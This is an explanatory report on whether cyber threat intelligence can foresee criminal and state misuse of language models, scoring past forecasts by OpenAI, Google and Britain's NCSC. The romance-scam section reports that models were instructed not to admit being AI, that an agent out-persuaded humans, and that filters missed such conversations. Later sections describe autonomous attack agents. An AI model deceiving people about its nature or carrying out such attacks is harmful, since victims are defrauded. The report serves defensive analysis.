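# Can cyber threat intelligence anticipate how language models will be misused?

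## What threat intelligence is and what it would mean to anticipate misuse

Cyber threat intelligence is the study of people who attack computer systems, so that defenders can act sooner and in the right place. Analysts try to learn who the attackers are, what they want, which methods they use, and which servers, domain names and accounts they work from. Banks, governments and security companies have done this for years. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, began more recently, because some of their users are criminals, spies or propagandists. Misuse here means a person or group using a language model to cause harm, such as by writing fraudulent emails, breaking into a company's network, or running fake social media accounts for a government.

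Standard definitions of cyber threat intelligence leave room for both anticipating misuse and describing it afterwards. *You Might Have Known It Earlier* (Paladini, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) adopts a widely used definition, "evidence-based knowledge" about existing or emerging dangers. The evidence necessarily comes from the past, but emerging dangers lie partly in the future. CREST, an industry body, wants assessments to be "predictive and actionable" (*What Is Cyber Threat Intelligence and How Is It Used?*, 2024). Yet Paladini and colleagues observe that the field mostly reacts. Analysts study an attack on one victim to protect the next, which relies on the modest prediction that the same people will do roughly the same thing again.

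### The intelligence cycle

CREST distinguishes between data, information and intelligence. A log of network addresses is data. Many logs combined to show a spike in suspicious traffic are information. They become intelligence once an analyst compares the spike with earlier incidents and can recommend a response.

Analysts describe intelligence work as a cycle that starts with a decision-maker's question, called the intelligence requirement. The requirement determines what analysts collect and from where. They then sort and analyse the material, pass the answer on in a form the recipient can use (dissemination), and learn whether it helped (feedback), which usually produces a new question. *A Blueprint for Collaborative Cybersecurity Operations Centres* (2026) counts six steps because it treats processing and analysis separately. The number matters little, and CREST acknowledges that in practice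 the stages overlap, with smaller loops inside the large one.

In an example from ordinary network defence, the security chief of an invented petrochemical company asks whether staff would notice an attack by APT33 and what they should block first. APT33 is a real hacking group that industry analysts consider state-sponsored, and *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a case study. The company's analysts collect published reports, their own mail and network logs, and a list that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compiled with industry partners. The list contains nine file fingerprints and email subject lines, five network addresses and seven domain names.

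The analysts learn from the reports that the group tends to start with a targeted email carrying a document that imitates a legitimate publication. The group then looks for administrators' passwords, and sometimes it ends by wiping hard drives. A single matching email should therefore cause more alarm than it would without the reports. The analysts send the list to the people who run the firewall and a one-page note to the chief. The chief asks whether the backups would survive a wipe, and that question becomes the next requirement.

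### The four practices

Setting intelligence requirements is the first practice examined here and the easiest to overlook, because it produces no findings. The requirements determine what analysts look for, and therefore what they will probably miss. CREST recommends writing them into a collection plan that lists the data needed and how to get it.

Adversary profiling means describing a threat actor (a person or group that carries out or attempts malicious activity) by identity, skill, resources, motives and habits, in order to predict behaviour. The Bank of England's *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations*, written for a programme that tests banks with simulated attacks, presents profiling as the way for defenders to do more than react. It says they should move from asking what happened, when and where to asking how, and then who and why. The hope is that motives and habits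 change more slowly than equipment.

In forum monitoring, analysts read hacker forums, criminal marketplaces and channels on messaging services such as Telegram, where attackers talk, trade and boast. Attackers may discuss a tool before they use it, so this practice may anticipate misuse more directly than the others. However, CREST notes that criminals have increasingly moved to private channels, and that more private channels take more work to get into and stay in.

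Indicator sharing is the exchange of traces that an attack leaves behind, so that others can search for them. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016), in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, written for the US standards agency NIST, borrow a slogan to say that it allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". A trace from a past attack can warn another organization, provided it arrives before the attacker does and the attacker has not changed it in the meantime.

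### Techniques outlast indicators

An indicator of compromise is a concrete trace such as a domain name, a network address or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). A technique is a recurring way of carrying out one step of an attack. The common reference for techniques is ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives attackers' goals and methods standard names and numbers. The American non-profit MITRE runs it.

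*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes a catalogue that breaks down attackers' behaviour into levels. A tactic is the reason for an action, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is the way to do it, such as copying stored credentials out of the operating system, and a sub-technique is a narrower version, such as reading them from the memory of one particular Windows process. A procedure, the lowest level, is what a given group actually did. The paper's example is the hacking group APT28 using PowerShell, a scripting tool, to get into that process. The catalogue also contains profiles of groups, listing their known aliases, software and techniques.

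MITRE first released ATT&CK in 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics. The part that covers company networks now has 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques, 15 tactics and 178 attacker groups, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the notes to the October release. It grows as analysts document what attackers do, and Strom and colleagues state that it records known behaviour and that nobody can list every procedure in advance. A defender can use it to predict that an attacker will use a familiar method, but it doesn't help with a method that nobody has seen yet.

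Techniques last longer because they are harder for an attacker to change. Paine and colleagues explain this with the "Pyramid of Pain", which ranks traces by how much trouble it is for the attacker to change them. File hashes are at the bottom, because recompiling a program or making a trivial change to it gives it a new hash. Network addresses and domain names take somewhat more effort to replace. Traces of how the malicious software behaves are harder still to change, and tools and techniques are at the top, because changing them can mean working out a whole new way to attack. A blocked hash may be useless by the next campaign, but knowing that a group always gets in through an unpatched flaw in the same software stays useful until the group finds another way in.

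Some attackers never change their files, however, so a hash can keep working against them. Longer-lasting signs of an attack are also less precise. A hash identifies one file, whereas a technique often looks like ordinary work. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to find out where they are, and technicians run it to fix a connection, so an alert on every use would give analysts more alerts than they could review.

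The same problem is worse with language models. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), added in March as technique T1682, describes attackers questioning a public AI service to pick and research their targets. The entry cites Kimsuky, which used models to identify think tanks and experts to target, and APT42, which used them to look for official email addresses, but a salesman might type the same requests.

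### What an AI developer can see and change

According to the same MITRE entry, much of this activity happens out of the target organisation's sight. A network defender watches one organisation's machines, usually their employer's. They see the attack arrive and know who the victim is, but see little of the preparation.

An AI developer has nearly the reverse view. Its usage records (data on accounts, prompts and the model's outputs) may show someone drafting a fraudulent email before any victim receives it, perhaps before the sender has chosen a victim. But the developer rarely learns whether the email was sent, whether anyone believed it, or how much money was lost.

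The other difference is that the developer makes the attacker's tool. Defenders against Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for authorised security testing that attackers also use, have to work from outside the tool. Paine and colleagues describe how these defenders recognise the servers behind it and block their addresses, a list they have to keep refreshing because attackers can easily move. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also close an account, train the model to refuse a request, or adjust the classifiers, programs that screen prompts and outputs for signs of abuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the Claude developer's public description of its team, includes both banning accounts and strengthening safeguards among the team's working steps. The older vocabulary still applies at least in part, since Anthropic has also mapped the activity of accounts it banned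 to ATT&CK.

A developer has this advantage only when it hosts the model. If someone downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained files) and runs it privately, the developer gets no usage records and cannot change that copy.

Developers can change their models, which also makes forecasts harder to judge. Attackers may respond to a safeguard by waiting, choosing another target, adding resources or changing their method, which Johnson and colleagues call "threat shifting". They can also switch to a competitor's language model. A developer that acts on a good warning may therefore never see the predicted misuse, and the warning will look like a false alarm.

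This report considers cases where the model works as built and the harm comes from how someone uses it. Attacks on AI systems themselves, such as corrupting a model's training data, are a separate subject. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) examines what threat intelligence would need in order to cover those attacks.

### Kind, actor, timing and scale

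A claim to have anticipated misuse can mean at least four things. An analyst might foresee the kind of misuse, who is behind it, when it happens, or its scale. A forecast can easily be right about one of these and wrong about another.

On 10 January, an analyst at an AI developer predicts that, by the end of June, a state-backed espionage group will use the company's model to write phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and will send at least 50,000 of them. The analyst also predicts that the emails will be in Portuguese and claim to come from Brazilian banks. The first such emails go out on 10 November. Two fraudsters with no connection to any government send 400 of them.

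The analyst predicted the kind of misuse correctly and in fair detail, but got the actor wrong, set a deadline that passed more than four months before the event, and overestimated the scale by a factor of 125. Whether the forecast was useful depends on what the company did with it. A classifier trained to catch fake messages from Brazilian banks would have helped as much in November as in June. But a team that spent the spring watching accounts with suspected links to foreign governments would have been watching the wrong people. Extra reviewers hired until the end of June would have left by then, and an alarm set to go off at several thousand similar emails would not have gone off at 400.

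A real case is somewhat similar. Paladini and colleagues recount that users of the website Hack Forums were discussing and sharing DarkComet, a program for secretly controlling someone else's computer, in 2008. It became widely known in 2012, when the Syrian government was found to have been using it to spy on activists. A careful reader of the forum could have predicted in 2008 that somebody would misuse the program, but would have needed a very different kind of evidence to predict that the Syrian government would do it, or in which year.

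From here on, anticipation means a specific statement about misuse, made before it happens and early enough to change what a defender does. "Criminals will use language models for fraud" was always going to be true, but it is too general to count as anticipation.

### Four yardsticks

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event it warns of, and it is negative when the warning comes after the event. In the Brazilian example, the warning about the kind of misuse came ten months ahead, but nobody foresaw the actor, so there was no lead time for the actor.

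Whether a source anticipates an attack depends on which date counts as the event. Paladini and colleagues measure "latency", the time between a term's first appearance on hacker forums and its first appearance in security reports. This is a reasonable stand-in for advance warning, but reports come after attacks. Suppose an attack takes place on 1 March, a forum thread mentions the malware on 10 March, and a security company reports on it on 1 April. The thread appeared 22 days before the report but nine days after the attack. The gap between misuse and report could be even wider with language models, because a developer may discover an account's activity long after it began.

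The next two yardsticks are the share of events that somebody warned of and the share of warnings that prove right. If a developer records 20 serious cases of misuse in a year, and its analysts issued 50 warnings of which ten came true, each for a different case, then they warned of half the events and a fifth of their warnings were right. Both figures are needed because an analyst can do well on the first by warning of everything, or on the second by predicting only what happens every month. Paine and colleagues describe the same trade-off for indicators, between false alarms and missed attacks, and say that its exact nature still needs research.

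The share of events that analysts predicted has another weakness as a measure for model misuse, because nobody knows the total number of cases. The 20 cases are those the developer found. If investigators used the analysts' warnings to decide where to look, predicted cases will be over-represented among the 20, and the analysts will seem better at predicting misuse than they are.

The remaining measure is whether the intelligence changed a decision. Johnson and colleagues write that outside information has value only as far as the recipient can act on it, and CREST's guide says that "Intelligence is useless if delivered too late." How late is too late depends on the decision. A firewall team can block a domain name within minutes, while retraining a classifier may take weeks, so three days' notice could be more than enough to block the domain but too little to retrain the classifier. This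 measure is the closest to the purpose of threat intelligence, but it is the hardest to apply from outside because it requires knowing what the developer would have done without the warning.

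## Reasons to expect, or not expect, that past attackers predict future misuse

Records of past attackers help analysts forecast misuse only to the extent that future attackers resemble past ones. Cybercrime researchers have good reasons to expect a close resemblance, at least among ordinary criminals. The reasons to doubt it are harder to test because they concern people and methods that nobody has recorded yet.

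### Why criminals repeat themselves

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) argues that new kinds of software flaw and new attack methods almost never come from the criminal underground, which lacks research money, trained researchers and equipment. Academics, security companies and governments produce them. Criminals innovate mainly by adapting mature products and finding ways to make money from them. Criminal start-ups also struggle more than legal ones because they have no investors to carry them through a bad year and the police may arrest their staff, so many experiments fail before they grow.

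Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, find that most apparent innovations in cybercrime were changes in volume, delivery or business model. When hackers stole customer details from the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015, the company called the criminals "very smart". They were teenagers using SQL injection, a way of slipping database commands into a website's input that was known before they were born. Almost everyone involved gains from calling an attack sophisticated. The victim gets an excuse, the police look better for solving it, and security companies sell more products. An analyst who believes these descriptions will therefore overestimate how quickly attackers change.

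Habits also persist because criminals share infrastructure and tools. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues describe an illicit economy that has industrialised around common infrastructure. A group that rents servers and buys scripts from the same suppliers as other groups probably won't redesign its business around a chatbot if it can add one to what it already does.

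If this is right, most misuse that developers find should be familiar crime, done faster or in more languages, and it should appear first where people already work from scripts. The argument is much weaker for attackers with research budgets. Collier and Clayton count Stuxnet, the malware built to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, among their exceptions, and Hughes and colleagues exclude governments and serious organised crime from their study.

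### Six stages of a criminal business, applied to romance scams

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, treat cybercrime as entrepreneurship and suggest that this may help predict which new crimes succeed. Hughes and colleagues use this framework as a six-stage model. A crime needs preconditions that make it possible, and criminals must overcome barriers to entry, such as missing skills. They then compete to find a path to scale, and bottlenecks slow them down. Weak defenders let the crime keep growing until saturation, when too few victims or other resources remain to support more of it.

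Romance-baiting scams are a good case for testing whether past attackers predict future misuse. The scammer builds an online relationship over weeks, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors.

The scam was suited to language models before they existed, because it runs on text and workers already copied and pasted from scripts. Models added fluent writing in many languages. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft a reply from the chat history.

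Barriers to entry are low. Setting up a social media profile with someone else's ID costs $70 to $100, and one trafficking victim said a copy of an investment website cost a little over $200. Full automation takes more work, because the researchers' own agent, a program that ran the conversation through a model, needed extra parts to remember earlier days, delay its replies, add typing errors and restart a conversation that had gone quiet. However, a one-sentence instruction stopped the models from admitting they were AI.

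Scam syndicates can grow by having each worker handle more victims. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on finding victims and winning their trust, which is the scripted part of the scam. Some syndicates were testing whether one worker with a language model could answer several victims at once. Syndicates can also grow by selling to other criminals, and UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, reports that they increasingly do.

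Cost was the main obstacle to automation. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model. Senior staff also collect the money themselves, because they consider this last step too important to delegate. Maimon, in testimony on romance fraud to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists "money movers" as a separate role. A chatbot can bring in more victims who are ready to pay without adding people to launder the payments.

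Defenses against romance baiting are weak. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through popular safety filters, which caught none of them because befriending a lonely person looks harmless. Scammers also move promising targets to encrypted apps, away from the platform's checks. These scams may reach saturation if potential victims become warier or run out, and some forum users studied by Hughes and colleagues complained that chatbots were already competing with them for lonely people.

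Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model can do the trust-building. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with both a human and a language model agent, believing both to be people. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners 18%, a difference of about six people. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, so experienced scammers might do better. But the agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now well out of date, so a current agent might do better too.

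A forecaster could therefore predict that syndicates will automate the conversations first and keep humans for the extraction. Full automation of the conversations would probably follow once models cost less than coerced workers, or once police raids make compounds too expensive to run. The forecast would be wrong if syndicates gave the extraction to models while humans kept handling the conversations.

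That is a reasonably specific forecast of the kind of misuse, with a hint about its scale, but it includes no date or name. The model also fits romance scams suspiciously well because the interviews were already available to fill it in. Its six stages have no weights, so an analyst could use it to explain either outcome, attributing a success to the low barriers and a failure to the bottlenecks.

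### Capabilities and people with no record

A new model capability might allow crimes that no past criminal could have tried. An analyst would then have to start from what the model can do. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) takes roughly this approach, dividing a fraud into six steps, from planning to reaching more victims, and considering how a model could help with each. But the steps come from UK fraud law and an analysis of past incidents, so they would not cover a fraud with a different structure.

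Hughes and colleagues object to relying on laboratory tests of what models can do, because experienced, well-equipped researchers can carry out attacks that criminals never adopt, such as Rowhammer, an intricate way of corrupting a computer's memory. Forecasts based on capability tests will tend to overestimate misuse, while those based on records of past attacks will tend to miss new kinds. If capabilities matter more than attackers' habits, serious cases without precedent should appear soon after models become capable of them. Hughes and colleagues' forum data end in December 2025, so they could not have seen the newest cases, and they allow that a major innovation could spread in 2026.

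Past attackers may not predict how newcomers will misuse language models. In *Cybercrime gangs as tech startups*, their own summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson and colleagues point out that the people who steal bank passwords online are not the people who used to burgle houses. The move online brought in criminals with different skills and backgrounds, and language models could do the same.

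Collier and Clayton describe a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire, with no previous convictions, who copied a gift voucher website in 2020 and bought Google adverts to put his version above the real one. The police found 12,000 credit card numbers on his computer, and his 197 PayPal accounts had received £323,000. An adversary profile would almost certainly have missed him, but a catalogue of known techniques would have covered his methods, because they were all standard. Newcomers are therefore a much bigger problem for profiling than for the study of techniques, unless their techniques are also new. If newcomers are responsible for much of the misuse of language models, a large share of the accounts that developers ban should have no link to any known group.

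Attackers also react to what defenders do. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) observes that cybercriminals, unlike criminals in the physical world, can move their operations at practically no cost. Interpol officials say that cheap AI tools help keep scam centres going while governments try to close them, according to *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Scam insiders told Gressel and colleagues about strict instructions to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

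A developer that explains in public how it caught someone misusing its model may therefore push the next attacker elsewhere. If so, misuse should fall at that developer after such a report or a new safeguard, and similar misuse should appear at a competitor or on an open-weight model. If misuse falls everywhere, the safeguard probably did more than move it elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues think safeguards slow the growth of misuse, even when people can get past them.

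### Why correct warnings fail

Even a correct forecast changes nothing if leaders dismiss it. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, a classic study of military and political intelligence, Betts (1978) argues that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He blames major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders and much less on analysts overlooking data, so he doubts that reorganising intelligence agencies will prevent them.

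Analysts disregarded warning signs of the October 1973 attack on Israel because of finished assessments that war was unlikely. In the Cyprus crisis a year later, decision-makers made the opposite mistake and followed the latest raw reports over finished assessments. A rule to trust finished assessments would have helped in 1974 but done harm in 1973.

False alarms make this worse. The Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. He was right in October but couldn't persuade his colleagues.

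Betts also repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming. He supposedly said, "I was only wrong twice," which is a success rate of about 96%. An analyst who predicts each year that misuse will look like last year's could be right as often and still miss a rare but serious change.

Some writers dispute that intelligence failures are inevitable. CounterPunch's *The Costly Failures of Intelligence* (2024), an opinion piece, calls Pearl Harbor, the 1973 war, and the attacks of September 2001 and October 2023 preventable, and blames poor analysis of adequate information. National Intelligence University (2024) reports that the United States predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its troop movements very precisely, but that many officials misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight. Famous failures may also make intelligence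 work look worse than it is. War Room magazine's introduction to an interview with Betts says that successes, such as thwarted attacks, are far more numerous but attract less attention.

The comparison with war is limited because people misuse language models every day, so analysts can find out fairly quickly whether they were right about the common kinds. Betts's account fits rare and serious misuse better. If it applies there, a developer that reviews such a case should find that somebody raised a warning and somebody else decided not to act. If nobody noticed anything, the fault lay in collection or analysis.

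### What silence on forums proves

Analysts who monitor forums often find nothing about the misuse they are worried about. This is more reassuring when they would have been likely to see any discussion that existed.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals are preparing a certain misuse. In 100 such cases, they would be preparing it in 50. If preparation shows up on the forums 20% of the time, the forums are silent in 40 of those 50 cases, and also in the 50 where nobody is preparing anything. Criminals are therefore preparing the misuse in 40 of the 90 silent cases, so silence lowers the chance from 50% to about 44%. If preparation shows up 80% of the time, criminals are preparing the misuse in only 10 of 60 silent cases, and the chance falls to about 17%.

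If a type of misuse has prior probability *p* and would be reported with probability *v* if it occurred, then its probability given no reports is *p*(1 − *v*) / (1 − *pv*).

Reading more forums helps only if the criminals might be on them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that there is misuse to find, and that each of three forums would independently have a 20% chance of revealing it. Silence on all three then lowers the chance of misuse to about 34%. If the criminals talk only in a private group, reading more forums adds nothing.

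The formula also works only if nobody discusses a misuse unless someone is preparing it, which is unrealistic on forums full of idle talk about AI. Suppose such talk appears in 30% of the cases where nobody is preparing the misuse. With 80% visibility, finding no discussion then leaves a 22% chance that someone is preparing it, instead of 17%, and finding a discussion raises the chance only to 73%.

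Hughes and colleagues argue that criminal misuse would be fairly visible, because they would expect a market in tools or guides to appear on the forums if criminals had found something that worked. This is persuasive for anything people want to sell to strangers, but much less so for a scam syndicate that trains its workers in-house and has no reason to ask strangers for advice. Every insider Gressel and colleagues asked was using ChatGPT daily, while the forums gave Hughes and colleagues little direct insight into professional fraud. Syndicates' misuse may become more visible if more of them sell their tools, because sellers have to advertise somewhere.

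Analysts can estimate visibility by searching the forum posts that preceded known cases of misuse. If they find traces of four cases in 20, visibility is about 20%, or perhaps lower, because cases that left traces are also the most likely to be discovered.

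## Published forecasts of misuse compared with what happened

OpenAI spent much of 2019 looking for signs that people would misuse GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and found very little. The company was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released the smallest of four versions in February and the largest nine months later, so it could watch what people did in the meantime. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what the company had seen and what it expected next. Those expectations can be checked against OpenAI's later account of how people misused its next model.

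### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill or money, some with a political cause and some just curious. The middle tier was people who could program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for skilled, well-funded groups that have long-term aims and, in many cases, work for governments.

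OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but these discussions seemed to follow press coverage and had declined by mid-May. These users showed little understanding of machine learning, and only a handful announced any plans. By November some were discussing spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had started writing code.

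The company concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than it had thought. It recognised that a lack of discussion on forums was weak evidence about governments, and admitted that it couldn't devote significant resources to fighting them.

Solaiman and colleagues also expected someone eventually to build a public interface for generating text at scale, because GPT-2 needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages. They compared such an interface to LOIC, a program that let people without technical skill join attacks that overwhelm websites. They considered it a substantial threat but wrote that it was "hard to predict exactly when it might occur". About seven months later, OpenAI itself began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 through such an interface. It started with a small group and reviewed what they were building, so the interface had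 more safeguards than the tool the company had feared, but it still made misuse of GPT-3 possible and visible.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. OpenAI had found less experimentation with language models on forums about malware, fraud and misinformation since the first wave of interest in GPT-2, and no successful deployments. This time it also asked professional threat analysts about state-backed groups. The analysts saw no discernible change in the kinds of operation that might benefit from language models. They thought the models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had shown convincingly that they were better than existing ways of producing text. OpenAI judged that misuse by less skilled people was not an immediate threat, but that much more reliable models could change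 this.

### What people did with GPT-3

OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Their purposes went well beyond propaganda. Some actors were promoting dubious medical products, and others were role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI said it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse, and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so common.

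The forecasts were partly right about the kind of misuse. The GPT-3 paper had listed spam alongside misinformation, phishing and fraudulent essays, but OpenAI paid more attention to propaganda than to spam. Racist role-play was not on the list. Analysts could have got the list roughly right and still prepared for the wrong things, because a developer can't decide where to put its staff from an unweighted list.

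The prediction about actors can't be scored because OpenAI didn't publish how many of the hundreds of actors belonged to each tier. Neither spam nor role-play requires a government's resources. That is consistent with the expectation that less skilled people would want to misuse the models, but less so with the reassurance drawn from watching those people on forums.

The GPT-2 report gave no date for misuse, and "not immediate" in the GPT-3 paper is too vague to test. Hundreds of attempts at misuse came to light within 21 months of the interface opening, but neither document predicted a number of cases, so their forecasts can't be checked against that figure either.

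The comparison is a little unfair to the 2019 forecast because OpenAI had usage records for GPT-3 but not for GPT-2, which anyone could download. Some people may have misused GPT-2 without the company finding out.

The emphasis on propaganda led OpenAI to limit the length of GPT-3's output, because earlier influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. This was a plausible extrapolation, but a pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk.

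In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations, none of which seemed to have gained much of an audience by using its models. The 2019 warning of propaganda was right about the kind of misuse but roughly five years early, judging by OpenAI's own published cases.

### Company assessments from 2024 to 2026

Later company assessments have mostly described what attackers are already doing. In February 2024, OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts linked to five state-backed groups, and wrote that GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for cyberattacks beyond what ordinary tools could do. The statement summarized tests of one model, but a reader could easily have taken it as a forecast for the next few years.

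Google has published the longest series, drawing on misuse of its Gemini models and on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident response company. According to Google Cloud, attackers were using Gemini mostly to be more productive up to January 2025. That had changed by November, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described attackers using new AI-enabled malware in active operations, including tools that change their behaviour while running.

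The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* was less alarming. It again described productivity gains, this time in reconnaissance, social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack) and malware development. The May edition described a transition to "industrial-scale application" of language models by attackers. That spring, Google also found what it believed was the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) developed with AI.

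The September edition, which Google Threat Intelligence Group subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, focused on agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (2026) describes the edition's main example. A criminal broke into one organisation's cloud account, then used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials. The campaign took less than six hours. According to CyberInsider, the agents fixed errors and changed network addresses without constant human help.

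CyberInsider also reports that Google had not by then seen any attacker running a system that found new flaws and exploited them in real targets entirely on its own. A Chinese-linked espionage group had tried to build an agent that would observe a target and choose its next action, but had not succeeded. These limits are more useful for checking forecasts than the misuse Google had seen.

Ten weeks later Google declared that "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived." Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, describes exploit_agent, a system Google found on an exposed server. It analysed software developers' published updates to identify the flaws they fixed, then wrote attacks on computers whose owners hadn't installed the updates. It could try those attacks without a person directing each step. Google found stolen data on the server but didn't disclose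 how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked this way.

The November announcement didn't strictly contradict the September one, because exploit_agent used flaws that were already public. But a defender who read in September that full autonomy had not arrived and concluded there was plenty of time would have been badly misled.

The intervals between these announcements shrank from nine months to ten weeks. Part of this must come from Google publishing more often, so the intervals are not a reliable measure of how fast misuse is changing. Collier and Clayton's work on "sophisticated" attacks suggests that security companies also benefit from announcing new eras. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, was more restrained than the slogan, telling reporters that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale. Matthews adds that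 some AI-written exploits failed and that the tools often left recognisable traces.

If Hultquist is right, the kinds of attack have been fairly predictable, but their speed and scale have been surprising. This fits the argument that criminals mostly adapt methods that already work. Recognising the method is of limited help to a security team that has hours to respond instead of the weeks it once had.

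These editions came late as warnings. The six-hour campaign took place between April and June, and Google published its account on 8 September, so other organisations learned of it at least ten weeks afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted as far back as December 2025. Such reports have a negative lead time for the events they describe, though they can still help people who haven't been attacked yet.

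Google Cloud also publishes an explicit forecast each year, based on the views of several of its security teams. The leading prediction for 2026 was that attackers would fully embrace AI, speeding up social engineering, malware creation and impersonation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud report warns of AI-driven cyberattacks and global extortion surge* (4 November 2025).

Hultquist told ITPro in September that everyone should assume all attackers now use AI. If he was right, this prediction came true, but he was stating an assumption and works for the company that made the forecast. More importantly, the February 2026 edition found that AI was already making social engineering and malware development faster in the last quarter of 2025, so much of the prediction was already coming true when Google published it. The prediction named no actors, gave no quantities and set no deadline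 shorter than a year. A defender who had already read the January 2025 findings would have learned mainly that the trend would continue.

Google (2026) wrote in February that other businesses with AI models would "likely" face attempts to copy those models "in the near future". This forecast is even harder to score, because almost any later case would confirm it and a lack of cases could not refute it.

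### The British government's assessments

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has made forecasts that are easier to check, because they have end dates and state likelihood in terms with fixed meanings. In British intelligence assessments, "almost certain" means a chance of at least 95%, and "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%.

*The Near-Term Impact of AI on the Cyber Threat*, from January 2024, predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, with the clearest gains in reconnaissance and social engineering. It also predicted that novices would get more help with basic tasks, but that only well-resourced groups would be able to use AI for sophisticated operations, and that they were unlikely to do so before 2025.

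The assessment did fairly well. Google found a year later that attackers were using Gemini mostly for productivity, which fits both the kind of misuse predicted and the timing. The assessment identified the actors correctly, but only in broad classes. It predicted that attacks would increase but not by how much, and they were already increasing, so this prediction was hard to get wrong. It is also hard to tell how many of the additional attacks happened because of AI.

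In May 2025 the centre extended the forecast to 2027. It expected AI to shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attacks on it, which had already fallen to days. It also judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027, because skilled people would still have to take part.

The first prediction, made about 18 months before Google announced finding exploit_agent, describes it quite well. The prediction is probably the best example here of anticipation in the sense used in this report, since it was specific enough to act on. An organisation that took it seriously in 2025 would have tried to install updates within days rather than weeks.

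The second prediction has less than a month to run, and whether it will hold is a close call. Whether exploit_agent counts as a counterexample depends on whether an attack on an already repaired flaw qualifies as "advanced", and on how much its operator did by hand. A single counterexample wouldn't make the forecast unreasonable, because "unlikely" allows for a chance of about one in three. To test the centre's probabilities, someone would have to collect many of its forecasts and check whether about 30% of the "unlikely" events happened.

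### AI disinformation in the 2024 elections

Forecasters were much less accurate about elections. The World Economic Forum surveyed nearly 1,500 experts for its *Global Risks Report 2024*, and they ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. The report linked the danger to AI and to the many elections due in that period.

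Meta said in December 2024 that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election campaign, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

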